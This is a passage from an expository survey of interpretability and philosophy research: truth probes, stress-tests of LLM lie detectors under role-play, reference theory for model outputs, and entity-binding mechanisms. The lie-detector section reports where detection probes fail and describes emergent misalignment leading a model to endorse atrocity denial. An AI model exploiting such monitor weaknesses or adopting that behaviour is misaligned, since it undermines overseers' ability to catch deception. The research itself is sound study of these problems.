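| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
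| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are impressive. In the first, U = (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.94, so the probes achieved 94% of the possible improvement over 0.49. Wording learned from comparisons of numbers seems unlikely to help with Spanish vocabulary.

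In the last two rows, the wording classifiers fell below chance because their clues reversed. A big first number makes "larger than" likely to be true and "smaller than" likely to be false. The 13B model's probe made almost exactly the same mistake, and the larger model's did no better than chance. On negated cities, the larger model did much worse than the smaller one. Transfer was weak when training included only one of two opposite forms and strong when it included both. Bürger's model predicts this for negation, and something similar may happen with "larger" and "smaller".

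Garg's baseline doesn't rule out every explanation based on language. A classifier trained on a few hundred sentences can't learn how often people write "Paris" near "France", but a language model can. To rule out familiar or probable wording as the explanation, researchers need cases where the probable answer is false.

### Truth, default belief and an adopted part

A model told to role-play a flat-earther will probably deny that the Earth is a globe, although it says the opposite when it answers as an ordinary assistant. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether probes follow the character's belief or the assistant's default belief, which the paper defines as what the assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie.

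Researchers collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. For each question, the model gave one answer as an assistant and one in character. The 15 characters included a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. A probe could tell the two answers apart just by detecting the instruction to play a character, so the researchers also placed both answers after the same role-play instruction.

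Further tests made the correct answer differ from something that usually accompanies it. In one, examples in the text made a false answer more probable than the true one. In another, the instructions described a character who privately believed a falsehood but might not say so. The third set correctness against compliance. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model either gave the right number in the wrong brackets, "(13)", or the wrong number in the right ones, "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of selected probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

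| Probe | Separate instructions | Same role-play instruction | Probable answer false | Character's belief false | Compliant answer false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| "Did you lie?" asked after the answer | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
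| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probes trained on plain facts did very well when the probable answer was false, which is good evidence that they weren't just measuring how likely the wording was. But they nearly always scored a wrong answer that followed the formatting rule higher than a correct answer that broke it. Only one of the eight earlier probes scored above chance on this test, and its scores were reversed on other tests. In ordinary use, true answers may also be the compliant ones, because developers train models to be honest and a false answer goes against that training.

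von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe partly on questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. Its success on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising. The role-play result is more informative, because it shows that removing these confusions in training helped with a different task. Yet on Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly and still scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same role-play instruction, so other confusions must remain.

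The new probe didn't follow the character's belief, but these results can't show whether it followed the assistant's default belief or the truth. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so the two always coincided. Telling them apart would require questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model's truth scores for a character's beliefs change when the model plays that character. They used 15 historical characters and false claims such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which Darwin would probably have accepted. They scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Instructions and examples in the text produced convincing characters but moved the scores very little.

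They also trained models in several ways. Character training taught a model a persona's voice and outlook, and then trained it on descriptions of itself in that persona. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. After a model had asserted a false claim, they challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows:

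| Training | Rise in truth score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| In-character questions and answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The first row suggests that a model can sound like Darwin while its internal state still marks the aether as false. But claims the character would have accepted scored higher than equally false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected, so playing the character did affect the scores somewhat. A claim's score also correlated weakly (0.21) with how likely the model was to defend it.

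The emergent misalignment result is less comparable to the table's first two rows than it looks, because those rows concern outdated beliefs, while the rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. Training also rotated the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.58 between the old and new directions, so the experimenters fitted a new probe to the misaligned model. The original probe gave an equal or larger rise, so refitting is unlikely to have created the effect. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

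The two studies' results seem to conflict on probes trained on plain statements. Such a probe was barely better than chance in the first study's role-play tests, but in the second it seemed to show that the model's representation of truth was stable. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their probe worked on chat-formatted text at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.92, but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. Von Klinski and colleagues' selection method usually chose a layer near the middle. Another possible reason is that the second study scored statements supplied by a user, not ones the model had produced in character.

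### From reading truth to using it

As with brain decoding, a probe that passes all these tests may still read information that the model never uses. Suppose a network stores truth twice, so that true statements give (1, 1) and false ones give (−1, −1), but later layers use only the second number. Probes with w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1) are both right every time. But adding 2 to the first number of a false statement gives (1, −1), and the network still outputs "false". Adding 2 to the second number instead changes the output to "true".

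In 2023, Marks and Tegmark showed that they could make models treat false statements as true, and vice versa, by shifting activations along directions they had identified. The same year, Kenneth Li and colleagues made a model's answers more truthful by shifting its activations along truth-related directions.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared how several probes' directions affect a model's output. They gave the model an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and pushed its last activation forwards or backwards along a truth direction. They measured the change in log-probability for the correct ending, "Latvia", and for a random ending of the same length. Suppose the forward push raises "Latvia" by 0.5 and the backward push lowers it by 0.3, while the random ending changes by 0.1 with each push. The effect specific to the correct ending is (0.5 + 0.3) − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.6.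 The subtraction removes any change that the push causes in all endings alike.

They divided each effect by the unexplained variation in the measurements and combined the results from 48 pairings of model and dataset. At the strongest intervention, the average effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.41 for Bürger's probe and 0.16 for the difference of means. Bürger's probe had almost as much effect as sAwMIL, although it was less accurate and generalised less well. How well a direction separates true from false statements is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it affects what the model writes.

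This experiment shows that the directions can influence the choice of a correct ending. It doesn't establish that the model normally relies on them, since a large push may start a process that ordinary inputs don't. A more direct test would be to remove the directions and check whether the model gets worse at telling true statements from false ones. "Latvia" is also the ending that people most often write after those words, so the push may favour familiar endings instead of true ones. The experimenters could test this with sentences whose familiar ending is false.

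## Reference and whether a language model's words and states have it

"The city of Riga is in Latvia" is true only if "Riga" refers to a particular city on the Baltic. Researchers who fit truth directions can take this for granted, because they write and label the statements and know which places the names refer to. Philosophers disagree about whether the same names refer to anything when a language model produces them, and about whether any of the model's internal states refer to anything.

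A name such as "Riga" refers to one individual. A kind term such as "elm" or "water" refers to a kind, and applies to every tree or liquid of that kind. An indexical such as "I", "here" or "now" follows a fixed rule but refers to different things on different occasions. "I", for example, refers to whoever is speaking.

### Descriptions and causal chains

According to description theories, a name refers to whatever fits the description that the speaker associates with it. This would explain how people can talk about someone who died before they were born. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives a counterexample modelled on one of Saul Kripke's. Luke's only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a sentence he read, which wrongly says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved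 that arithmetic is incomplete." His description fits Gödel, so a description theory implies that his word "Peano" refers to Gödel and that his message is true. But the message is false, because it is about Peano.

A description theorist could switch to the description "the person whose contemporaries called him 'Peano'". But we can suppose that both men's contemporaries called them "Georg Kreisel", and that people only later started using the names we know. Luke's word would still refer to Peano.

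Kripke's alternative, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), is a causal chain. Someone names a thing, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. Each new speaker has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark doesn't have this intention, so she starts a new chain.

Kind terms have causal chains too, but Putnam thought deference to experts also mattered. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

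In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an example from Gareth Evans in which a name changes its referent by accident. A youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the old villagers take him for Turnip. At first the name still refers to the youth. But as the villagers see more of the stranger, he becomes the source of most of what they associate with the name, and eventually it refers to him. Evans concluded that a name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. Reference still depends on a causal link, but not necessarily one to the original naming.

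### Whether words learned from text can refer

The sceptical argument about language models, which people often trace to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, goes roughly like this:

1. A model trained only on text receives nothing but forms, meaning symbols and their arrangement.
2. The arrangement of symbols doesn't settle what they refer to.
3. The model has no other connection with the things people write about.
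4. So nothing settles what its words refer to, and they don't refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller's own argument is slightly different. Bender and Koller discuss meaning in general and conclude that a model can't *learn* it from form. Even if they are right, a word might refer to something without the model having learned what it refers to.

Their reply to the sceptic starts from Luke:

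1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano.
2. Luke has never met Peano, couldn't tell him from Gödel, and has only one substantial belief about him, which is false.
3. So reference doesn't require experience of the referent, an ability to recognise it or true beliefs about it.
4. Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.
5. Members of that community also wrote the model's training text, so "Peano" has the same history there.
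6. So if the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.

They agree with the sceptic that the arrangement of symbols doesn't settle reference, but they deny that a model can be connected with the world only through something it perceives or understands. The history of the strings is also a connection, even if the model has no access to it, just as Luke has no access to the history of the name he uses. If ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, their trail has no such history, so it doesn't refer to anyone.

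Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion depends on models belonging to the community, which they don't claim to have shown. One reason for doubt they consider is that a member may need to be able to draw the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". But language models are better placed to learn connections between words than anything else.

They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber where his only contact with the world is a text screen. If he learns to write "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would accept that he has referred to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a person who wants things (he also writes "Get me out of here!") and presumably means what he writes.

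Steffen Koch defended a stronger Kripkean claim in 2025. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* summarises it, names in model-generated text can refer because they inherit their reference from the training data through a mechanism that preserves it. Koch extends this to "paradigm terms", presumably words like "tiger" that people introduced using sample cases. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggested in 2024 that a model's words could refer even if the model isn't a member of our community, because training makes its output sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

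Cappelen and Dever also start from Kripke, but think his account is too specific to humans. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that labels loan applicants as high risk. It has never taken part in a naming ceremony, and it doesn't intend to use words as others do. They propose to keep the general pattern of Kripke's account and drop the details that only people satisfy. For SmartCredit, training replaces the naming ceremony. Its output refers to the property of being high risk because programmers labelled past applicants as high or low risk and adjusted the network until its output matched the labels.

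This leaves several choices open. Suppose a programmer labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk by mistake. Every applicant with that label is either high risk or one of A, B and C, but the programmer meant to mark only high risk. Cappelen and Dever would interpret AI systems by whichever rule gives their users the most knowledge, which presumably favours plain "high risk". They accept that a system's output could then come to refer to something else because its users' interests had changed, even if the network stayed the same. This dependence on users' interests makes reference much less useful for explaining what the network does.

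### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. They argue that he can do so only because he has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Their argument has two premises:

1. A word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its user has suitable intentions.
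2. Language models don't have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes she means that. Most people would still judge she has said something false, so her intention seems to matter more than the obvious interpretation. They then extend the point to all words. Any string could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker's attitudes have to connect it with the conventions of one of them. These attitudes can be implicit, since children use words successfully without the concept of a convention.

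To support the second premise, they point out that a model splits text into tokens that may not match meaningful units, and that it encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. They add that training rewards only predicting tokens, so any intentions a model had would be about tokens.

The point about vectors is true only of the embedding layer. Attention then brings in information from earlier words, so by the later layers the vector at "bat" can be quite different after "In the cave she saw a" and after "The umpire inspected the". The claim about training is also premature. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it developed states that track the pieces on the board. These replies show only that the reasons given don't rule out intentions, not that models have them.

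Mandelkern and Linzen think that to refer with a word, a speaker needs only some implicit intention to use it as her community does. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than small children.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why people learn so much from meaningless output. They say readers give it an "ersatz meaning" by pretending a competent speaker wrote it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot mentions bats, readers assume the word stands for the animal because that interpretation is most likely to teach them something. But on this view, a reader who took it to stand for sports equipment would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood, which is hard to believe. The view also makes fact-checking awkward, an objection Baggio and Murphy raise against similar views in *On the referential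 capacity of language models*. If "Peano" refers to no one in a biography written by a model, the biography contains no errors about Peano, only errors in how readers interpret it.

They make a better point about shared names. On Cappelen and Dever's version of Evans's theory, a system can refer to whoever is the dominant source of the information it received in training. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source of what a chatbot learned about the name "Muhammad", the chatbot would seem to refer to him even while giving a customer named Muhammad his credit score. The obvious remedy is to also count the information in the current conversation, most of which comes from the customer. But then the name's history in the training text is not enough to determine whom it refers to.

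### "I", "here" and the internalist rejoinder

Baggio and Murphy call themselves internalists because they think meaning depends on what goes on in speakers' minds. They accept that the externalist argument may work for names and kind terms, but they don't think it works for most of the language. "Democracy" and "love" have histories of use, but it's unclear what object those histories lead back to. "Here" and "now" need a speaker with a position in space and time, and a model has no obvious position. "Us" and "them" depend on whom the speaker has in mind.

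Some indexicals could still work without a speaker who has a location. Cappelen and Dever imagine Lockdown, a program that reports whether it is safe to go outdoors. Its verdict is about Oslo when Albert runs it there and about Stockholm when Beth runs it there, because the place being assessed provides the context, wherever the servers are. It is harder to say what "I" refers to. When a chatbot writes "I made a mistake", the word might refer to the weights, the copy running in that conversation or the character the model is playing, and people may not yet have settled on a convention. Even if "I" has no definite referent in a model's output, "Peano" could still have one.

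Baggio and Murphy also reject the idea that words connect with the world at all. They revive a claim from the 1950s, associated with P. F. Strawson, that people, rather than words, refer to things. Luke's message and the ants' trail consist of identical marks, and the difference, they argue, lies in how the reader's mind responds to them. But a reader who mistook the ants' trail for a message from Luke would respond just as she would to a real one, and there would still be no message.

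They suggest that a model's text can be *about* whatever it would have been about if a person had written it, such as electrons, even though neither the model nor its words refer. This gives fact-checkers most of what they need. It also makes their disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen smaller than the rest of their paper suggests, since Mandelkern and Linzen had already set aside whether the model itself refers.

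### Profiles of use

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts that chains of use connect words with things, but objects to treating reference as a single link between a word and an object. Since we can't inspect another person's mind, we judge whether she is referring to Paris by her ability to answer questions about it, distinguish it from other places, accept corrections and continue the conversation. The paper calls this pattern a referential profile, which includes the descriptions, memories and social uses that go with an expression.

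Profiles are useful where chains don't determine what a word refers to. The training text contains many uses of "Paris" that lead back to the French capital and some that lead back to the town in Texas. Both chains are available whenever a model writes the word, so something about the context has to select one. On this account, training turns patterns in human writing into numerical relations among weights and activations, and the context brings out some of these relations and suppresses others.

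A profile can't replace the chain, though. Luke's profile for "Peano" is very thin, and the little it contains fits Gödel. If the profile alone determined whom he was referring to, the account would be a description theory again. The paper avoids this by treating human dealings with the world as the source of any reference a model has, and it calls that reference derivative.

### Output words and internal states

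Most of this dispute is about whether the words a model produces refer, and answering that doesn't settle whether its internal states do. The word "Peano" in a photocopied biography refers to Peano because the copier has preserved what the author wrote, even though nothing inside the copier stands for him. Conversely, Othello-GPT's internal states may represent squares on a board, whether or not the strings it outputs count as words.

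The two claims also need different evidence. For the output word, we would ask where the string came from and whether the model belongs to a community that uses it. For an internal state, we would ask what it carries information about, what training selected it for and how the rest of the network uses it. If Mandelkern and Linzen's argument works, it shows that the word "Peano" can refer when a model outputs it, but it gives an experimenter no reason to label any particular direction in activation space "Peano".

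### The permutation argument

The permutation argument is a more general reason to doubt that an experimenter could read reference off a system's internal structure. We can reassign the referent of every name in a language without changing the truth value of any sentence, as long as we adjust the predicates to match. *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams 2005) traces versions of the argument to Richard Jeffrey and Quine in 1964, and to Davidson and Putnam in the late 1970s.

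Swapping Paris and Rome in the small language with "pa", "ro" and "fra" ("is in France") was a simple case. If we add "ber" for Berlin, we can shift every name by one city, so that "pa" refers to Rome, "ro" to Berlin and "ber" to Paris. We also shift the predicate, so that "fra" applies only to Rome.

| Sentence | Usual referent of the name | Usual truth value | New referent of the name | New truth value |
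|---|---|---|---|---|
| pa fra | Paris | true | Rome | true |
| ro fra | Rome | false | Berlin | false |
| ber fra | Berlin | false | Paris | false |

The method works for any number of things. Let r(n) be the usual referent of a name n, and let A be the set of things a predicate usually applies to. Let φ be any rearrangement that sends each thing to exactly one thing and no two things to the same thing.

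1. Under the new scheme, n refers to φ(r(n)).
2. The predicate now applies to φ(x) for every x in A, and to nothing else.
3. So the predicate applies to the name's new referent exactly when it applied to the old one.
4. "Not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they operate on, so longer sentences keep their truth values too.

"Everything is fra" and "something is fra" also keep their truth values, because φ covers everything there is. Three cities have six possible arrangements, including the usual one, and ten cities have more than three million.

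Williams proves the stronger result that the two schemes give every sentence the same truth value in every possible situation, so their agreement about "pa fra" is not luck. On the new scheme, "fra" applies to a city if and only if the city one step earlier in the rearrangement is in France. If France ceded Paris to Belgium, "pa fra" would become false on the usual scheme. It would also become false on the new scheme, where "pa" refers to Rome, because the city one step before Rome is Paris.

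Quine and Davidson concluded that reference is inscrutable, meaning there is no fact about which of these schemes is right. Putnam used the argument against the view that words correspond to a world of objects in just one way, whatever speakers do or believe.

Suppose a model has internal states p, r and b for three names and a state f for a predicate. Two experimenters know every relation among these states and every sentence the model treats as true. One labels p, r and b as Paris, Rome and Berlin. The other labels them as Rome, Berlin and Paris, and changes the label on f to match. Both will predict the same result for every probe and intervention, because the labels play no part in the computation.

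The rival can keep his scheme even if the structure is richer. Paris is about 880 kilometres from Berlin and 1,100 from Rome, and Rome is about 1,180 from Berlin. Suppose p is 8.8 units from b and 11 from r, and r is 11.8 from b. Then only the experimenter's labels make the gaps proportional to the distances between the cities. But the rival can say that a gap stands for a different relation, the distance between the cities one step earlier in the rearrangement. On his scheme p and r stand for Rome and Berlin, so the gap between them stands for the distance from Paris to Rome, which is about 1,100 kilometres.

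### Natural properties, causes and "just more theory"

The rival's relation looks contrived, and David Lewis thought this counts against it. He held that some properties are more natural than others, independently of how anyone describes them. Physics discovers the most natural properties, and any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of those. Being the image of a cat under some rearrangement takes even longer to define than being a cat, which already takes a long definition. Lewis proposed that correct interpretations assign more natural properties where possible. This favors the usual scheme over the rearranged ones, but only because of the properties they assign to predicates, not the objects they assign to names, since Rome is no less natural a thing than Paris.

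Williams defends Lewis's proposal against several objections but finds a problem that is harder to answer. A theorem of logic guarantees that any consistent set of sentences has interpretations that make all of them true while pairing the names with arbitrary things. These interpretations aren't made by modifying the usual one, so they may be no more complicated than it is. Lewis's proposal also doesn't settle which of two sets of things a model's states refer to when both sets are equally natural and fit the states equally well.

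Causal theorists reply more directly that "pa" refers to Paris because people who dealt with Paris passed on the name, however many other schemes preserve the truth values. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". Suppose we add a word to the language, "lin", which relates a name to the city where its chain of use began. The sentence "The name 'pa' is lin to pa" is then true. But a rival scheme on which "pa" refers to Rome can also reinterpret "lin" so that it relates the name "pa" to Rome. The sentence is still true under that scheme, so adding it to the theory doesn't rule the scheme out.

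Lewis and others replied that Putnam had mistaken the requirement. A causal theorist requires an interpretation to follow the causal links, rather than to make the sentence about causal links true. Similarly, a building inspector who requires fireproof doors won't accept a certificate that uses "fireproof" to mean "painted green". Putnam can still ask what makes the words "causal link" refer to causal links, and the causal theorist will have to answer that causal links do. That answer is circular, but no more viciously so than the Canberra planner's use of reference to study reference.

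Williams also argues that the permutation argument threatens only theories on which words refer to whatever the best overall interpretation of a language's sentences assigns to them. These theories are vulnerable because they start from whole sentences and work back to the words, whereas a causal theory starts from the words and their histories.

If the causal reply is right and the history of "Paris" is what rules out Rome as its referent, then someone studying a network will not find the facts that rule out Rome in its activations. The experimenter usually has those facts anyway, because she knows which city people use the word for. She brings them in with her labels, as with the probe for "dog".

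## Internal states that keep track of entities

The history of the name "Paris" connects it with a city, but that history lies outside the network. Researchers can still look inside for a state that keeps track of Paris, or of a character called Ann, while a model processes a text. Suppose the text is "Ann has the key, Bob has the map. What does Ann have?" An experiment on it could find any of these:

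- A state that links the two mentions of Ann, or links Ann with the key. It would work just as well for a character nobody had heard of, so it has no referent of its own. At most it shares whatever referent the name has in that text, as "she" does in "Ann lost the key and she is upset".
- A state that stands for a particular known entity, such as Paris. To count as referring to Paris, it would have to respond to the city under many descriptions, respond to little else and guide the output. It would also need whatever connection with the city the right theory of content requires.
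- A state that follows an entity's condition, such as who has the key now. To be about the key's actual condition, it would have to depend on where the key is, and not only on where the text puts it.

### Labels that link Ann with the key

The text has only just introduced the fact that Ann has the key, so the activations have to link "Ann" with "key" and keep that pair apart from "Bob" and "map". In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that the model gives each pair a label, which they called a binding ID, and adds it to the activations of both words. An attribute a with label k then has the activation

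Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k),

where f(a) depends on the word and b(k) on the label.

In an invented example, the third number in each vector is a label, which is 1 for "Ann" and 2 for "Bob". "Key" has the activation (4, 0, 1) and "map" has (0, 4, 2), so the key has Ann's label and the map has Bob's. Adding (0, 0, 1) to the vector for "key" and subtracting it from the vector for "map" gives (4, 0, 2) and (0, 4, 1). The first two numbers still identify the words, but the map now has Ann's label and the key has Bob's.

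Feng and Steinhardt did the same in LLaMA-30B, using texts about two people who each live in a country's capital. They estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 texts. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that matched the text.

| Labels swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the countries | 0% | 3% |
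| Those of the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The proposal predicts the recovery in the last row, because swapping both sets of labels restores the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The labels also transferred between tasks. In texts with three people, labels taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for labels taken from the same kind of text and 31 per cent for random vectors. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model linked entities and attributes in another way.

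This is excellent evidence that the labels do the linking, and good evidence that they don't refer to anyone. A label links things only within one text, so the vector that marks Ann in one text can mark a green square in another.

### Looking back for the answer

To use a label, the model has to find the matching word when the question arrives. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a process they call a lookback. In a simplified form, it would work like this for Ann and Bob:

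1. The model labels the people and objects by order of appearance, so Ann and the key are first, and Bob and the map are second.
2. It copies Ann's label to the token "key". This copy is the address.
3. When the question mentions Ann, it copies her label to the last token. This copy is the pointer.
4. An attention layer matches the pointer with the address and brings back the label of the key. A second lookback uses that label to fetch the word "key".

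They tested the process on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story the right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and in a paired story it was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activation at the last token from the "tea" story into the "coffee" story. When they did this after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B, the output changed to "tea", so the copied activation already held the answer. Between layers 34 and 52, the output instead changed to "beer", the first drink in the "coffee" story. There the copied activation apparently held something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the "coffee" story.

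The experimenters predicted a particular new answer and got it, which is clearer evidence of this than a probe could have given. However, the stories had only two characters, and the main experiments used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues did find the mechanism in two other models and in a separate set of stories.

Order of appearance turns out to be a poor guide in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters and found three ways of retrieving an answer at work together. Their design needs at least four pairs. Adapted to Ann and Bob, it uses these two texts:

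- Original: Ann has the key, Bob has the map, Cleo has the lamp, Dan has the coin. What does Dan have?
- Alternative: Bob has the key, Ann has the lamp, Cleo has the map, Dan has the coin. What does Ann have?

The experimenters copy the activation at the last token from the alternative text into the original, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new output depends on what the activation carries:

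| What the activation carries | Name of the mechanism | Output in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| "The second pair" | positional | map |
| "Whatever Ann has" | lexical | key |
| A direct pointer to the word "lamp" | reflexive | lamp |
| Nothing relevant | none | coin |

The reflexive mechanism helps with questions such as "Who has the key?", where the answer is "Ann". The vector at "Ann" can't contain anything about the key, because the key is mentioned after it.

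With 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism worked well at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20 per cent of outputs in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score of the i-th candidate as

Y(i) = w_P N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_L [i = i_L] + w_R [i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the places in the list that the three mechanisms pick out, and the weights w set their strengths. N is a bell curve around i_P, so places near i_P also get some weight. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the model's output probabilities, this formula scored about 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.5 scored by treating every candidate as equally likely.

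Adding filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism, and with 10,000 tokens of filler the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The way a model encodes word positions may also affect the mix of mechanisms. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) compares encodings by the ratio P/(L + R), the share of cases in which retrieval is positional divided by the share in which it is lexical or reflexive.

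All three mechanisms pick out places or words in the text. The lexical one comes closest to tracking a person, since it uses the name "Ann", but it would presumably work just as well if "Ann" named a boat.

### When Ann and Bob swap

Suppose the text continues "Ann and Bob swap what they are holding." The model could update its record at once, so that Ann's label goes with the map, or it could keep the old labels and apply the swap only when someone asks a question.

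Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found evidence that four Gemma and Llama models keep their original labels after a swap and account for the swap when they retrieve an answer. Their texts put a rabbit, a sock and a toy in three boxes and then swapped the contents of two. Similarly, if Ann has a key and Bob has a map and they swap, a model would keep label 1 on Ann and the key and label 2 on Bob and the map. When asked what Ann has, it would change label 1 to label 2 and retrieve the map from its original place in the text.

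Replacing the activation at the end of the swap sentence with one from another text had only a limited effect, on the box the question was about. If the model had updated its whole record at the swap, the answers for every box should have changed. Replacing the activation at the last token, where the model answers, had a stronger effect for all three boxes. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89 per cent of answers right, compared with 100 per cent for the full model and 34 per cent for random sets of heads. The details differed between the Gemma and Llama families, and Oh and Demberg point out that they studied only single swaps of one-word objects between lettered boxes.

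Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that models combine the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than following a series of changes step by step. When something leaves a box, the models mark it with a tag that suppresses it everywhere. The researchers used this finding to predict several kinds of mistake, which the models then made. For example, if Ann throws away her key and Bob still has his, a tag on "key" might stop the model from mentioning Bob's.

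*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found that, at an object's own token, the object's colour was only slightly easier to decode than a rival object's colour. This advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences, although the model still had access to the original words.

Models trained specifically to track rearrangements can also do so without keeping a running record. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) identifies two algorithms that they learn. One resembles combining neighbouring moves into larger ones. If Ann and Bob swap twice in a row, for example, the swaps cancel, so there is no need to work out who held what in between. The other first uses a shortcut to rule out some outcomes. For instance, three objects have six possible arrangements, but only three can result from an even number of swaps.

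So an experimenter who looks for an internal state that represents "Ann has the map" right after the swap may find nothing, even though the model will answer correctly a moment later. This is a problem for the idea that tracking an entity's condition means having an internal state that changes whenever the entity does.

A state can also contain the right information without the model using it. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience or honesty. The activations for one character encoded that character's trait and, in a largely separate set of directions, the previous character's trait. The model used the information about the previous character to work out who came after whom, but not to answer "Is anyone in the story tall?", even though a linear probe could read the answer from it.

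Bogdan and Lindsey also tried sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which seem to need two links on one word. Open-weight models performed near chance on these, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle them. Most of the evidence here comes from small open models, so it's risky to generalise from it to the most capable ones.

None of these states follows the real key, for the same reason that the model's activations didn't change when Sunak left office.

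### Features for a bridge, a state and an invented name

Unlike Ann, the Golden Gate Bridge appears all over a model's training text, so the weights can supply information about it. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide the evidence into three parts:

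- It was sensitive to the bridge. It was active for descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", in several languages and even for pictures.
- It was specific. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it weakly at most.
- It affected the output. When the experimenters amplified it and asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the model answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself".

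The feature's response to pictures is the most informative of these findings, because it can't depend on the words "Golden Gate". Amplifying the feature is less informative, since it doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary strength. Beckmann and Queloz also note that researchers still dispute whether sparse autoencoders find features that the model uses.

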